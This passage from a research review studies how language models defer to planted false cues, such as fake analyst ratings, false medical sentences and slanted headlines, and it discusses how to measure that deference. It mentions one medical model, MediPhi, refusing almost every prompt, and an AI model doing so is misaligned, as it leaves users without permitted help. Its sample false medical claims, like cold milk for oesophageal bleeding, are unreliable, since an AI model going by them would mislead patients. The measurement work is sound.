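- one version for each of the other two ratings
- a placebo version, in which an irrelevant sentence replaces the rating

Running the clean version several times shows how often the model's answer changes when the input doesn't. If the model switches between bullish and neutral on 8% of reports without a cue, and adding the cue changes its answer on 10%, the cue has had very little effect.

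Using both false ratings removes the need for the main assumption behind the Fin-Bias estimates. If a model's clean answer differs from the analyst's rating, it matches one of the two false ratings. Averaged over both versions, the clean answer therefore matches the planted rating by chance in exactly half of these disagreements. Separate results for each false rating also show whether a false HOLD has more influence than a false SELL, and how many answers a false SELL moves only as far as neutral.

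The placebo is needed because deleting the sentence that contains the rating also deletes other information. The first sentence of the Bank of America report, for example, also names the company, gives a target price of $30 and mentions the first-quarter results. For Oracle, the placebo could be "We are maintaining our coverage of Oracle Corp.", which keeps the name and the style but states no opinion. If answers with the placebo differ from those in the clean run by more than the usual variation, the placebo is the better baseline.

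Everything else should stay the same across versions, including the prompt, the model version and the temperature. The design needs nine runs per report, or 1,800 runs for 200 reports. At Fin-Bias's average length, the model would read about 7 million tokens in total.

With 200 reports, a measured rate of 33% has a 95% margin of error of about 6.5 points either way, calculated as 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the rate and n is the number of reports. The cue effect is b − c, where b is the share of answers that move onto the cued answer and c is the share that move off it. Its margin of error is 1.96 × √((b + c − (b − c)²) ÷ n). If 56 of 200 answers move onto the cued answer and 2 move off it, the cue effect is 27 points, also with a margin of about 6.5 points. The two false versions of a report are not independent, so using both does not give the precision of 400 separate reports.

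Extra runs cannot shrink this margin very far. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently each time, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Repeated runs average out only the prediction noise. Reducing the data noise requires more documents, and halving the margin takes four times as many. The paper also finds that comparing two models question by question, rather than by overall score, can reveal differences several times smaller. Even so, a test on 200 reports would easily distinguish a model with a cue effect of 50 points from one with 27, but could not reliably distinguish 27 from 25.

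## When is following the cue a mistake?

Whether a false rating makes a model's answers worse depends on what counts as a correct rating.

### Three standards of correctness

A model's answer can be judged against the analysts' own view. They rated Oracle a hold, so a model that answers bearish gets their opinion wrong. The answer can also be judged against the rating a competent reader would reach from the evidence in the body of the report, or against the later return on the shares.

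An answer can be right by one standard and wrong by another. Suppose Oracle's shares had fallen far behind the market in the three months after the report. A model that answered bearish because of the planted SELL line would have been right about the return but wrong about the analysts' view and the evidence, while a model that read the report closely and answered neutral would have been wrong about the return. The analysts' view and the evidence can also point to different answers. In the Bank of America report, the analysts chose buy, but the evidence could also support neutral. In Fin-Bias, the analysts' ratings match the later return on only a third of reports.

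Hu and Zhao ask each model for "your own investment rating", so the task is not to repeat the analysts' view. Investors care about returns, but nobody knows them when a report comes out. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that a change of answer should be judged by the support available at the time. Good evidence sometimes points to the wrong answer, and an unsupported claim can turn out to be true. That favours the evidence standard for judging how well a model reads, but it doesn't settle whether the rating in the report's first sentence, called the headline below, is part of the evidence.

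### The case for trusting the headline

A headline rating is evidence, because the analyst who gave it may know more than the report contains. Analysts question a company's managers and build their own forecasts, and a 3,000-word report leaves out much of what they learn.

Human analysts sometimes gain by deferring to better-informed colleagues. In *Balancing Act*, Peyravan, Rountree and Sivaramakrishnan studied companies that had taken out large shared loans. Analysts with ties to the lenders probably had access to private information. After a loan, the forecasts of analysts without such ties were more likely to move toward those of the better-connected analysts, and they became more accurate. The stock market also reacted less to these revised forecasts, presumably because they contained less new information.

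Bayes' rule gives the weight that a headline deserves. Suppose the body of a report makes bullish nine times as likely as neutral to be the right rating, and rules out bearish. The headline says neutral. The reader should then update the odds as follows:

*odds of neutral with the headline = odds of neutral without it × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing this headline if neutral is right, divided by its probability if bullish is right. If headlines are wrong 5% of the time, the ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19. This raises the odds of neutral from 1:9 to 19:9, a probability of 68%. If headlines are wrong 20% of the time, the ratio is 4, and bullish remains the better answer, with a probability of 69%.

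| Headlines that are wrong | Likelihood ratio | Probability of neutral | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 92% | Neutral |
| 5% | 19 | 68% | Neutral |
| 10% | 9 | 50% | Either |
| 20% | 4 | 31% | Bullish |
| 50% | 1 | 10% | Bullish |

Whether following the headline is a mistake depends on how reliable such headlines are. Here there are two possible ratings, and judging from the evidence gives the wrong one 10% of the time, so the reader should follow the headline only if such headlines are wrong less than 10% of the time.

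The calculation assumes that errors in the headline are independent of errors in the body, as when someone mistypes the headline or forgets to update it. If an analyst's optimism has shaped both, they are not independent pieces of evidence.

A headline's reliability also depends on which rating it contains. Analysts so rarely recommend selling that misprints in 26 of the Fin-Bias reports, or about one in 340, would make half of all SELL headlines false, so a reader would have good reason to doubt the Oracle line before reading any further.

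### What this means for the experiments

A model that weighted headlines correctly for ordinary reports would still follow some of the false ones in Fin-Bias, so the ideal score on that test is probably above zero. Nobody has worked out what that score should be.

Deferring to the headline is also easier to justify for a model that reads poorly. When the rating is missing, Mistral-7B fails to give the analysts' rating on 21% of reports. If real headlines are wrong less often than that, the model would match the analysts' view more often by copying the headline than by reading the body. This justifies copying only when the model is asked for the analysts' view. If it is asked for its own judgment of the evidence, it has not done the task by copying.

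Shapira and colleagues tested whether models consider a source's stated reliability. They gave four recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Opus 5, factual multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly without help, then added a wrong answer from a source that was supposedly right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The models adopted the wrong answer more often as the stated accuracy rose. Bayes' rule requires a change in this direction, but the experiment does not show whether the changes were the right size. An attack success rate would count every switch to the wrong answer as a failure, even when the model had been unsure and the source was supposedly right 90% of the time.

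Deferring too little can also be a mistake. In another of their tests, Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook or an expert, the figures were 27% and 98%. In half of these cases, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was right. Opus 5 rejected more of the false suggestions, but it also rejected corrections it should have accepted.

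Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, use Bayes' rule to separate reasonable changes from excessive ones. They ask a model how likely an outcome is before it sees a piece of evidence, and how likely the evidence would be if the outcome were true or false. From these answers they calculate how likely the outcome should be once the model has the evidence, and compare this with what the model actually says. In the example above, the calculation would be:

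*probability of neutral = (0.95 × 0.1) ÷ (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) = 0.68*

A model that answered 90% would be giving the headline too much weight by its own estimates. This method needs no correct answer, which suits investment ratings, but it tests only whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other. A model that wrongly believed headlines are never mistaken would pass by always following them. Hu and Zhao collected single ratings without probabilities, so their data can't show which models gave the headline too much weight by this test.

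The error rate in these calculations also depends on what the reader wants to know. The headline misstates the analysts' conclusion only when it is misprinted or out of date, which is presumably rare in published reports. If the reader wants to know how the shares will perform, the headline is also wrong when it accurately reports a mistaken forecast.

### How well the ratings predict returns

Hu and Zhao compared both the analysts' and the models' ratings with later returns. To remove the effect of the wider market, they used the market model, a standard method in finance:

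*return on the share = α + β × return on the market + error*

Here β measures how strongly the share moves with the market, and α is the average return that the market does not explain. If a share with a β of 1.2 gains 8% while the market gains 5%, the market accounts for 6% and the remaining 2% is the abnormal return. Hu and Zhao added up the daily abnormal returns over 60 trading days, or about three months, because analysts usually update their forecasts every quarter. Within each year, they labelled the top 30% of reports bullish, the bottom 30% bearish and the middle 40% neutral.

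By this standard, the analysts were right on 33.1% of reports. Most models scored between 32% and 34% when shown the analysts' rating. Scores ranged from about 26% to 34% without it. The four commercial models improved by 0.6 to 0.9 points without the rating, but many of the open models did much worse.

These figures mean little without a baseline. Hu and Zhao compare the models with the analysts, but not with simple rules that ignore the reports. The scores for such rules can be calculated from the number of reports with each label, and the table lists them beside some of the paper's scores.

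| Rule or rater | Right about the return |
|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B, rating removed | 26.4% |
| Always bullish | 30.0% |
| Always bearish | 30.0% |
| Random ratings in the analysts' proportions | 32.8% |
| GPT-5, rating shown | 33.0% |
| Analysts | 33.1% |
| GPT-5, rating removed | 33.6% |
| Mistral-Nemo, rating removed | 34.3% |
| Always neutral | 39.9% |

If ratings were unrelated to returns, 32.8% of them would be expected to match the label. The analysts rated 72.3% of reports bullish, 27.4% neutral and 0.3% bearish. (The paper prints 24.74% for neutral, but its count of 2,432 reports gives 27.4%.) Multiplying each share by the frequency of the matching label gives 0.723 × 30.0% + 0.274 × 39.9% + 0.003 × 30.0%, or 32.8%.

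The analysts did 0.3 points better than this, well within the margin of error of about one point. On this test, their ratings contain almost no information about returns. That may be partly unfair to them, because the labels force 30% of companies into the bearish group, which the analysts hardly use, and a buy rating may refer to a longer period than three months. Other investors can read the reports too, so the share price may already reflect them.

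A headline's likelihood ratio for these labels is close to 1, so a reader should give it almost no weight when predicting them, but a great deal of weight when judging what the analysts think.

The models' small improvements without the rating aren't evidence of better judgment either. Neutral is the most common label, so changing 10% of answers from bullish to neutral adds about one point on average, even if the model picks those reports at random. Every model scores more than four points below what it would get by always answering neutral.

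### Scores below chance

The lowest scores are harder to explain. Ratings chosen without any knowledge of returns should score between 30.0% and 39.9% on average, whatever the mix of answers. But seven open models scored between 26.4% and 27.8% when they weren't shown the analysts' rating, and random variation is too small to account for the gap.

Hu and Zhao take the fall in accuracy as evidence that the models "rely heavily on human opinions to perform well". But a model that lost a useful opinion and started guessing should not fall below 30%. To score that low, a model would have to choose the wrong rating systematically, which requires some information about returns.

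More likely, some answers were unusable, perhaps because they were not in the requested format, and the scoring counted them as errors. If a fifth of GLM-4-9B's answers were unusable and the rest scored 33%, its total would be 26.4%, which is the reported figure.

This explanation works only if the agreement score leaves out unusable answers and the accuracy score includes them. GLM-4-9B agreed with the analysts on 86.2% of reports when the rating was missing. If that figure includes every report, at most 13.8% of the answers were unusable, which is too few to produce the whole drop. It is also unclear why removing one sentence would make so many answers unusable. Hu and Zhao do not say how they handled such answers, so the cause remains unknown.

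### Can returns show that deference does harm?

The accuracy test compares reports that show the true rating with reports that show none. Hu and Zhao do not give accuracy for reports with a false rating, so they have no direct measure of the harm from planted cues.

Such a measure would probably show little harm in any case. Suppose a model copied every false rating, and each false rating was equally likely to be either of the two incorrect ones. About 36% of its answers would be neutral, 50% bearish and 14% bullish. If the ratings were unrelated to returns, the model would score 33.6%, slightly above the analysts, despite ignoring the evidence in every report and misstating the analysts' view every time. A measure that scores such a model above the analysts can't show whether deference is harmful.

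The evidence standard would be more useful here. Several experienced analysts could rate each report without seeing its headline, and researchers could then compare a model's answers with theirs. Following a headline would be easiest to defend on the reports where the analysts disagreed.

### Models may remember what happened

Returns are also a doubtful test because language models learn from news written after the events they are asked to predict. A correct forecast about the past may therefore come from memory.

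Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, tested Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They gave it only a company's name, its stock symbol and a date, and asked whether the share price rose or fell that day, with "unknown" as a third option. In July 2020, the photography company Kodak announced a government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose about 318% the next day. For that date, the model gave "up" a probability of 99.99%, though the prompt contained no news.

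Across many companies, the model often named a direction for dates before its training data ended in December 2023, but almost always answered "unknown" for later dates. Gao and colleagues then had the model predict the next day's share price from news headlines. Its predictions were more accurate for the companies and dates it seemed to have memorized, and this advantage disappeared for 2024.

Larger commercial models can also recall market history. *Profit Mirage* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok-3 on 2,000 questions about 2022 and early 2023. The models did best on questions about how shares had reacted to particular events.

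The Oracle and Bank of America reports both date from 2020, years before the models that Hu and Zhao tested came out, so memory could have raised some of the accuracy scores. It can't have helped much overall, because the scores are close to what random ratings would achieve.

Memorized information could still affect the results for false ratings. A model that has memorized how Oracle's shares performed after September 2020 could reject the SELL line without using the evidence in the report. The comparison with the clean run is still valid because the model has memorized the same information in both conditions, but low deference is then weaker evidence that it read the report carefully.

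### Forecasts built on a genuine consensus

Company earnings are a clearer outcome than share prices because a company reports one figure each quarter. In *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested 13 open models on Form 10-Q, the quarterly report that US public companies file with the SEC. The models read the section where managers discuss the company's results, typically about 6,500 words long, and forecast the next quarter's earnings per share.

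The model made the forecast in two ways. In the direct version, it gave its own figure. In the anchored version, it chose an amount to add to or subtract from the consensus, which is the average of the analysts' forecasts. Both prompts included the consensus, so the comparison is between two ways of using it.

In the direct version, 41.1% of the models' forecasts fell between the lowest and highest analyst forecasts for the same company. Anchoring the models to the analysts' consensus raised this to 59.5%, but the anchored forecasts were further from the earnings the companies later reported.

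The size of the loss in accuracy is uncertain. Wang and colleagues report that the average error rose by 10.8, without giving a unit. If this means dollars per share, it is surprisingly large, because the prompt limited the adjustment to $3 in either direction. A few companies with extreme figures may dominate the average. The comparison with individual analysts is less sensitive to such cases and shows a smaller loss. With anchoring, the models beat the median analyst about as often as without it, but they beat the best analyst 7.4 percentage points less often.

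The experiment used the genuine consensus, so it does not test whether models resist false information. The anchored prompt also included an instruction to stay close to the consensus unless the filing gave strong reasons to move, so some of the extra agreement came from following that instruction.

Wang and colleagues also asked the models to score each filing by how well the shares were likely to do just after it appeared. On average, adding the analysts' forecasts and recommendations to the filing did not improve the ranking of companies, which fits the finding in Fin-Bias that analysts' opinions were little help in predicting returns. Adding figures comparing each company with others filing on the same day improved the ranking slightly.

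To check whether the model was remembering what had happened, they removed company names, stock symbols and dates from the filings and tested one model again. The correlation between its ranking for the first trading day and actual returns fell only slightly, from 0.076 to 0.072. The model therefore did not depend on these details to recall what had happened, although it could still have recognised some companies from the remaining text and figures.

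## Do models defer in medicine and other subjects too?

Models defer to false statements in medicine as well as in finance. On the 10,932 medical questions in MedMisBench, a single false sentence lowered the average accuracy of 11 model configurations from 71.1% to 38.0%. But these questions are much shorter than an analyst report. Hospital notes are more like a report, but the one large test that uses them measures something slightly different from deference.

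### How MedMisBench works

Zhou and colleagues began with 25,726 questions from five existing collections. Most of the questions they kept come from medical exams. Another 2,197 are Chinese questions that follow a patient through care, and 93 come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions.

A language model kept only the questions for which one kind of false claim could plausibly support every wrong option without making the correct answer wrong. Gemini-3-flash, a Google model, then wrote a true sentence for the correct option and a false sentence for each wrong one. This produced 48,889 false sentences.

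The false sentences for a question all give no source, all report what the patient or a relative believes, or all cite an authority such as a guideline or a discharge note. They also share one of five kinds of false content. The table gives a shortened example of each kind and its average attack success rate when the model sees one false sentence.

| Kind of false content | Example | Questions | Attack success rate |
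|---|---|---|---|
| Invented exception | The mother's recent whooping cough vaccine exempts the family from preventive antibiotics | 2,191 | 64.1% |
| Wrong threshold | Heart attack patients need metoprolol whenever their systolic blood pressure is above 90 | 1,342 | 60.9% |
| Reversed order or relationship | The sepsis protocol puts the antibiotic before the confirmatory scan | 1,772 | 53.4% |
| Misread symptom | Fever, flank pain and blood in the urine count as a kidney infection | 4,513 | 50.4% |
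| Irrelevant detail | A recent blister on the eyelid means that the eye infection is herpes | 1,114 | 20.9% |

Most of these are evidence cues, unlike the SELL line in the Oracle report. Irrelevant details do the least damage, perhaps because they leave intact the medical rules the model needs, while a wrong threshold or an invented exception replaces a rule. But the five kinds of cue also suit different questions, which may explain part of the difference in damage. For instance, an invented exception makes sense only in questions about treatment.

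### The effect of one false sentence

Zhou and colleagues tested four commercial models, each at two levels of reasoning effort, and three open models. Each model answered the questions with no planted sentences, then with the false sentence for one wrong option, and separately with the sentences for all the options. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model and reasoning effort | Accuracy, clean run | Accuracy, one false sentence | Attack success, one false sentence | Attack success, all sentences |
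|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-pro, high | 83.5 | 29.9 | 65.0 | 8.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-pro, low | 83.1 | 32.6 | 61.7 | 6.9 |
| GPT-5.4, medium | 81.3 | 53.0 | 36.1 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.4, none | 74.9 | 47.8 | 39.6 | 8.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, medium | 77.6 | 37.2 | 54.0 | 19.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, minimal | 71.0 | 47.4 | 37.5 | 18.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium | 75.6 | 47.5 | 39.9 | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 70.3 | 43.2 | 42.6 | 9.4 |
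| Gemma 4 26B | 68.6 | 30.6 | 59.4 | 31.7 |
| MedGemma 27B | 49.7 | 22.2 | 65.1 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 47.0 | 27.1 | 65.1 | 41.1 |

Most of the average attack success rate of 51.5% comes from answers that moved to the cued option (45.4 points).

A model's accuracy in the clean run poorly predicts how well it resists the false sentence. Gemini-3.1-pro at high effort is slightly more accurate than GPT-5.4 at medium effort (83.5% against 81.3%), but it loses 65.0% of its correct answers when the false sentence is added, compared with 36.1% for GPT-5.4. Gemini's attack success rate is about the same as those of Qwen3.6-27B and MedGemma 27B, the two least accurate models. MedGemma is a version of Google's Gemma built for medicine, but this specialisation did not prevent it from being misled.

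When Gemini-3.1-pro changes a correct answer to a wrong one, it picks the cued option about 97% of the time, compared with about 70% for Qwen3.6-27B and MedGemma 27B. A larger share of the two weaker models' changes therefore looks like general confusion rather than deference to the false claim.

A model related to Gemini-3.1-pro wrote the false sentences, but its writing style does not explain why Gemini-3.1-pro does badly. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write new false sentences for 600 of the questions. On those questions, Gemini-3.1-pro's attack success rate was 63.8% with the original sentences and 63.0% with the new ones.

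More reasoning lowered the attack success rate by about 3 points for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but raised it by about 3 points for Gemini-3.1-pro. Gemini-3.1-flash-lite changed most. With more reasoning, its accuracy rose from 71.0% to 77.6% in the clean run but fell from 47.4% to 37.2% with the false sentence. Accuracy was measured on every question in both runs, so the fall cannot come from harder questions entering the sample.

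The extra reasoning raised Flash-Lite's attack success rate by 19 points for invented exceptions but only 5 for irrelevant details. This may be because a model that reasons for longer applies a false rule to the case more thoroughly, but Zhou and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### A true sentence beside the false ones

When the models were given the sentences for all the options, including the true one, the attack success rate fell from 51.5% to 18.7%. Average accuracy was 70.5%, almost the same as in the clean run.

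Accuracy stayed stable even though many answers changed in both directions, as in the earlier example of Flash-Lite. Based on each model's clean accuracy and attack success rate, about 12 answers in every 100 went from right to wrong on average, and about 11 went from wrong to right. On the 1,544 expert-level questions from MedXpertQA, accuracy rose from 48.7% to 56.3%, although the models lost 25.5% of the answers they had first got right. Someone who relies on a model that was answering correctly therefore can't use overall accuracy to judge whether it will keep doing so.

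The lower attack success rate does not prove that the models weighed the claims well. If every sentence made its own option more attractive by the same amount, the effects would cancel out, and each model would choose the answer it preferred in the clean run. That can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy on the questions from Humanity's Last Exam rose from 21.3% to 35.1%, and cancelling out would not turn wrong answers into right ones. The models could therefore sometimes pick out the true sentence even when they could not work out the answer alone. The true sentence may also read differently from the false ones, since Gemini-3-flash wrote it without the distortion they share.

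Results also vary much more by model here. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini-3.1-pro lose fewer than 10% of their correct answers, but MedGemma 27B loses 52.0%.

### What the clinicians found

Adding a false sentence is a fair test only if the original answer remains correct. Zhou and colleagues asked 14 clinicians, clinical students and clinical researchers from seven countries to check a sample, and they completed reviews of 89 questions. The reviewers judged that the original answer remained correct for 84% of these questions and that the added sentence was clearly false for 73%.

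Some of the changed answers may therefore have been defensible. But even if models justifiably changed their answer on every question where the falsehood was unclear, those changes would make up only about half of the 51.5%.

The panel also judged the models' responses to these questions. It found that 38.2% of the responses were wrong, relied on the false sentence and could have led to serious harm. This figure uses the more severe rating when two reviewers disagreed. It falls to 20.2% if we count only the responses that both reviewers put in that category.

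Neither figure estimates how often models give dangerous answers in general, because the reviewed sample seems to contain disproportionately many wrong answers. Of the reviewed responses, 84% were wrong, but the three configurations that produced them are wrong only about 60% of the time on a similar mix of questions with a false sentence.

### False advice in hospital notes

A discharge note, which records a patient's hospital stay and the advice given on leaving, is closer in form to an analyst report. In *Mapping the Susceptibility of Large Language Models to Medical Misinformation* (2026), Omar, Sorin and colleagues used real notes from MIMIC, a database of hospital records. According to *Accessing LLM vulnerability to medical misinformation*, a summary on HealthManagement.org, two physicians inserted one false recommendation into each note. The researchers then prompted the models to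 identify any medically incorrect or fabricated information.

One note included a false recommendation that patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus drink cold milk. Other false recommendations were to avoid citrus before laboratory tests and to dissolve a laxative in hot water to activate it. More than half of the models accepted at least some recommendations like these.

Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements*, an article for the German technology site Heise, that overall the models accepted the false claim in 46.1% of the prompts with discharge notes, but only 8.9% of the time when the claim came from Reddit. According to Dennstädt, the study covered 20 models and more than 3.4 million prompts. But *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a press release from Mount Sinai, the medical school where Omar's team did much of the work, gives nine models and more than a million prompts.

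Eyal Klang, one of the study's senior researchers, argues in the Mount Sinai release that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct. The gap between the notes and the Reddit posts fits that view, but the claims in the two sets also differ. The Reddit set includes a claim about the rectal use of garlic, which is easier to recognise as bad advice than a warning about citrus. A cleaner test would put the same claim into both kinds of text.

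A model may also accept a false claim out of ignorance rather than deference. If it didn't know that cold milk was bad advice, it had no contrary answer to give up, and the rest of the note may not contradict the recommendation. However, the prompt warned the models to look for errors, so a model simply asked to summarise the note might repeat false claims more often.

Larger models did better on this test. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% of the false claims on average, whereas those with more than 30 billion usually accepted less than 25%. GPT-4o accepted 10.6%. In Fin-Bias, by contrast, a model's size was a poor predictor of how well it did. Larger models may know more medicine, which helps them recognise false advice but is less useful for deciding whether to trust an analyst's rating. One medical model, MediPhi, accepted no false claims, but only because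 it refused to answer almost every prompt.

### When a summary or a forecast contradicts the numbers

Analyst reports combine prose with figures, and the two can disagree. Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) studied such conflicts using invented data in *When Text and Numbers Disagree*. The model receives 16 readings of a risk score between 0 and 1, taken one minute apart, and a one-sentence summary that describes the trend without figures. It has to predict whether the next reading will be above or below 0.5, and only one of the two sources points to the right answer.

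Carletti and colleagues ran 2,000 cases in each condition on seven small open models. The models were usually right when given only the correct source. When the sources conflicted, the four Qwen3 models favoured the numbers, and the larger ones sometimes scored below 50% when the text was right. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B relied more on the text, and Gemma-2-9B was the most balanced.

Another condition more closely resembles the SELL line. The model sees either the readings or the summary, along with a forecast from an external tool. The prompt describes the tool as having analysed the same observations, but gives no reasons for the forecast and no record of the tool's accuracy. The forecast is always on the wrong side of 0.5.

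The readings give good grounds to reject the forecast. They typically change by less than 0.1 from one minute to the next, and the forecast would usually require a sudden jump of about half the scale. Yet when the readings or summary came before the forecast, the Qwen3 models and Gemma-2-9B often scored close to zero, meaning they gave the forecast's answer almost every time. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B did so much less often.

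In Fin-Bias, the order was reversed, and Llama-3-8B agreed with the false rating far more often than Gemma-2-9B. A model that resists a false verdict in one setting may therefore follow one in another. Llama-3-8B may have ignored the forecast partly because it is worse at reading numbers. It made more mistakes than Gemma-2-9B when it saw only the readings.

Small changes to the prompt can also matter more when sources conflict. Carletti and colleagues changed the order of the two answer options, and which one was labeled A, while keeping the evidence the same. This changed Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 20 points on average when text and numbers conflicted, but by about one point when there was a single source. The largest Qwen3 model's accuracy changed less under conflict, by 5 or 6 points. Results from a single prompt, like those in Fin-Bias, could be sensitive to similar details.

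### Slanted headlines, with and without the article

A headline can slant a story without stating anything false. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, wrote five Chinese headlines for each of 30 real and 30 invented events. One headline was neutral, one used a negative verb, one used emotional wording with an approximate number, one took a positive angle and one used the passive voice. Four Chinese models rated how severe each event was and how misleading the headline was, both on five-point scales.

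Compared with the neutral headline, the emotional one raised the severity rating by 0.65 to 0.88 points, depending on the model. The positive one lowered it by 0.34 to 0.52 points. The results were similar for real and invented events, so the models' memory of the news cannot explain them.

When a model sees only a headline, the wording is its only evidence of how serious the event was, so a higher rating is not clearly a mistake. Zhou and Zhang therefore also supplied the article, which reduced the shift in severity by 54% for MiMo-v2.5-pro, 64% for LongCat-2.0, 75% for DeepSeek-v4-flash and 80% for Dots3-note-preview. If these reductions apply equally to the emotional headlines, about 0.2 to 0.35 points of their effect remained when the model had the article.

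The models also rated headlines with a negative verb as 0.33 to 1.06 points more misleading than neutral ones. In a small comparison with 20 people, the difference was 0.76 points, so the models' reactions to the wording were not unusual.

Headlines from real news outlets had a weaker effect on severity ratings. In 29 pairs, the manipulative headline raised the rating by 0.19 to 0.54 points. Such headlines are fairly common, especially in health news. Zhou and Zhang classified 63,926 Chinese headlines from 2026 and found suspense, threats or several manipulative devices at once in 25.2% of those about health.

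The size of these effects is uncertain because Zhou and Zhang give no confidence intervals and the experiment covers only 60 events. The emotional headline also replaces an exact number with an approximate one, so some of its effect may come from the missing information rather than the tone.

### Comparing the tests

The table sets these tests beside Fin-Bias.

| Test | Length of text | Form of cue | Is there counter-evidence in the text? | Measure | Result |
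|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fin-Bias | About 3,000 words | False rating in the first sentence | Yes, in the body of the report | Agreement with the false rating | 38% on average |
| Zhou and colleagues, one sentence | An exam question | Made-up medical claim | Partly, in the patient's details | Attack success rate | 51.5% on average |
| Zhou and colleagues, all sentences | An exam question and a sentence per option | Made-up claim for each wrong option | Yes, a true sentence for the correct option | Attack success rate | 18.7% on average |
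| Omar and colleagues | A discharge note | False recommendation | Not necessarily | Share of prompts where the model accepts the claim | 46.1% on average |
| Carletti and colleagues, forecast | 16 readings or a one-sentence summary | False forecast | Yes, in the readings or summary | Accuracy | Near zero for some models, much higher for others |
| Zhou and Zhang, headline only | One headline | Emotional wording | No | Change in severity on a five-point scale | 0.65 to 0.88 points |
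| Zhou and Zhang, with article | A headline and its article | Slanted wording | Yes, in the article | Reduction in the severity shift | 54% to 80% |

These percentages cannot be ranked against one another. The 38% for analyst reports is a share of all the cases, unlike the 51.5% for medical questions.

The two results are closer when the medical one is recalculated from the published figures as a share of all questions. Multiplying each configuration's clean accuracy by its targeted attack success rate shows that about 33% of the medical questions moved from the correct answer to the cued one, compared with an estimated cue effect of about 30 points in Fin-Bias. The medical figure leaves out questions that a model first got wrong and then answered with the cued option, so the full cue effect in medicine is probably somewhat larger.

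Even with a shared measure, the comparison would not be fair, because the tests use different models and different kinds of cue. They also differ in the number of possible answers. When Carletti and colleagues offer two options, every wrong answer matches the false forecast, including those caused by confusion. The medical questions have between five and six options on average, so a confused model is less likely to pick the cued answer by chance.

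Comparisons within a single study are more reliable, and they suggest that counter-evidence in the text helps models resist misleading cues. Adding the other sentences, including the true one, cut the attack success rate on the medical questions by almost two thirds. Adding the article cut the effect of a slanted headline by more than half. But in Fin-Bias the models have thousands of words of counter-evidence and still defer on many reports.

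One reason may be that the true sentence in a medical question supports one option directly, while a reader has to weigh the whole analyst report to reach a rating. The forecast test does not fit this explanation well, because its readings point plainly to the right answer and several models ignored them. However, those models were all small, and no experiment has yet varied only how directly the counter-evidence answers the question.

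## Does it matter whose word the cue appears to be?

The SELL line in the Oracle report appears to come from the analysts who wrote the rest of it. To find out how much this matters, a researcher would keep the claim and change only the source it is attributed to, such as a brokerage in one version and an anonymous forum user in another. Any consistent difference between the answers would then be due to the source.

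Many comparisons between sources do not meet this standard. In MedMisBench, false claims that cited an authority had an attack success rate of 69.5%, compared with an overall average of 51.5%. But each question came with only one type of source, so the authority claims also differed from the others in what they said and which questions they accompanied.

### How models rank sources

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, kept the claims fixed. They tested 13 open models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families on questions about invented people, buildings and organisations, which the models could not answer from memory. Each prompt contained two tables about the same person or thing that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to say which value was right, A or B. Every model saw all 7,440 pairs of tables in both orders, since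 many models favour a table because of its position.

The sources are invented too, so what a model has learned about a real newspaper can't influence the result. They include government agencies and newspapers in fictional towns, people with common American names, and social media users such as @GrantedMortal7505.

Schuster and colleagues read the probability of each answer directly from the model, first with no sources and then with a source above each table:

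*source preference = probability of A with the sources named − probability of A without them*

Suppose a model gives A a probability of 50% when neither table has a source. If this rises to 62% when A comes from a government agency and B from a social media user, the source preference is 12 percentage points in favour of the agency. Subtracting the original 50% removes any preference the model already had for A, much as the clean run does for a planted cue.

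All 13 models favoured a table with a source over one marked "No source available". When both tables had sources, the models generally ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and people and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers, but a person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

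In another version of the test, Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered". This is the best answer when no sources are given, because the two values are equally plausible, but seven of the models gave it a probability below 3%.

The values are equally plausible, so the source is the only reason to choose one over the other, and the experiment can't show whether a government label would outweigh 3,000 words of contrary evidence. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports that a preferred source can sometimes override the content completely, though these preferences vary by model and situation. A vague label may have almost no effect. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), attributing a statement to "a person" or to a language model changed four models' agreement with it by less than 1% on average, and not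 always in the same direction.

### Repetition can outweigh the source

The preference for government agencies is easy to reverse. Schuster and colleagues set one table from an agency against the same conflicting information from social media, which they presented in three ways:

| Social media side | Average change in source preference | Which side the models then favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with a copy of the table | 33.9 points | Social media |
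| Two users, named above a single table | 6.2 points | Government |
| One user, whose table appears twice | 30.0 points | Social media |

A second name above the table had little effect on the models' preference, but a second copy of the table changed it, even though the copy came from the same account. A careful reader would do nearly the opposite, giving two independent users somewhat more weight than one and ignoring a second copy from the same user. The models seem to respond to how often the text appears rather than to how many sources support it, so a diagnosis copied from note to note in a hospital record could mislead them too.

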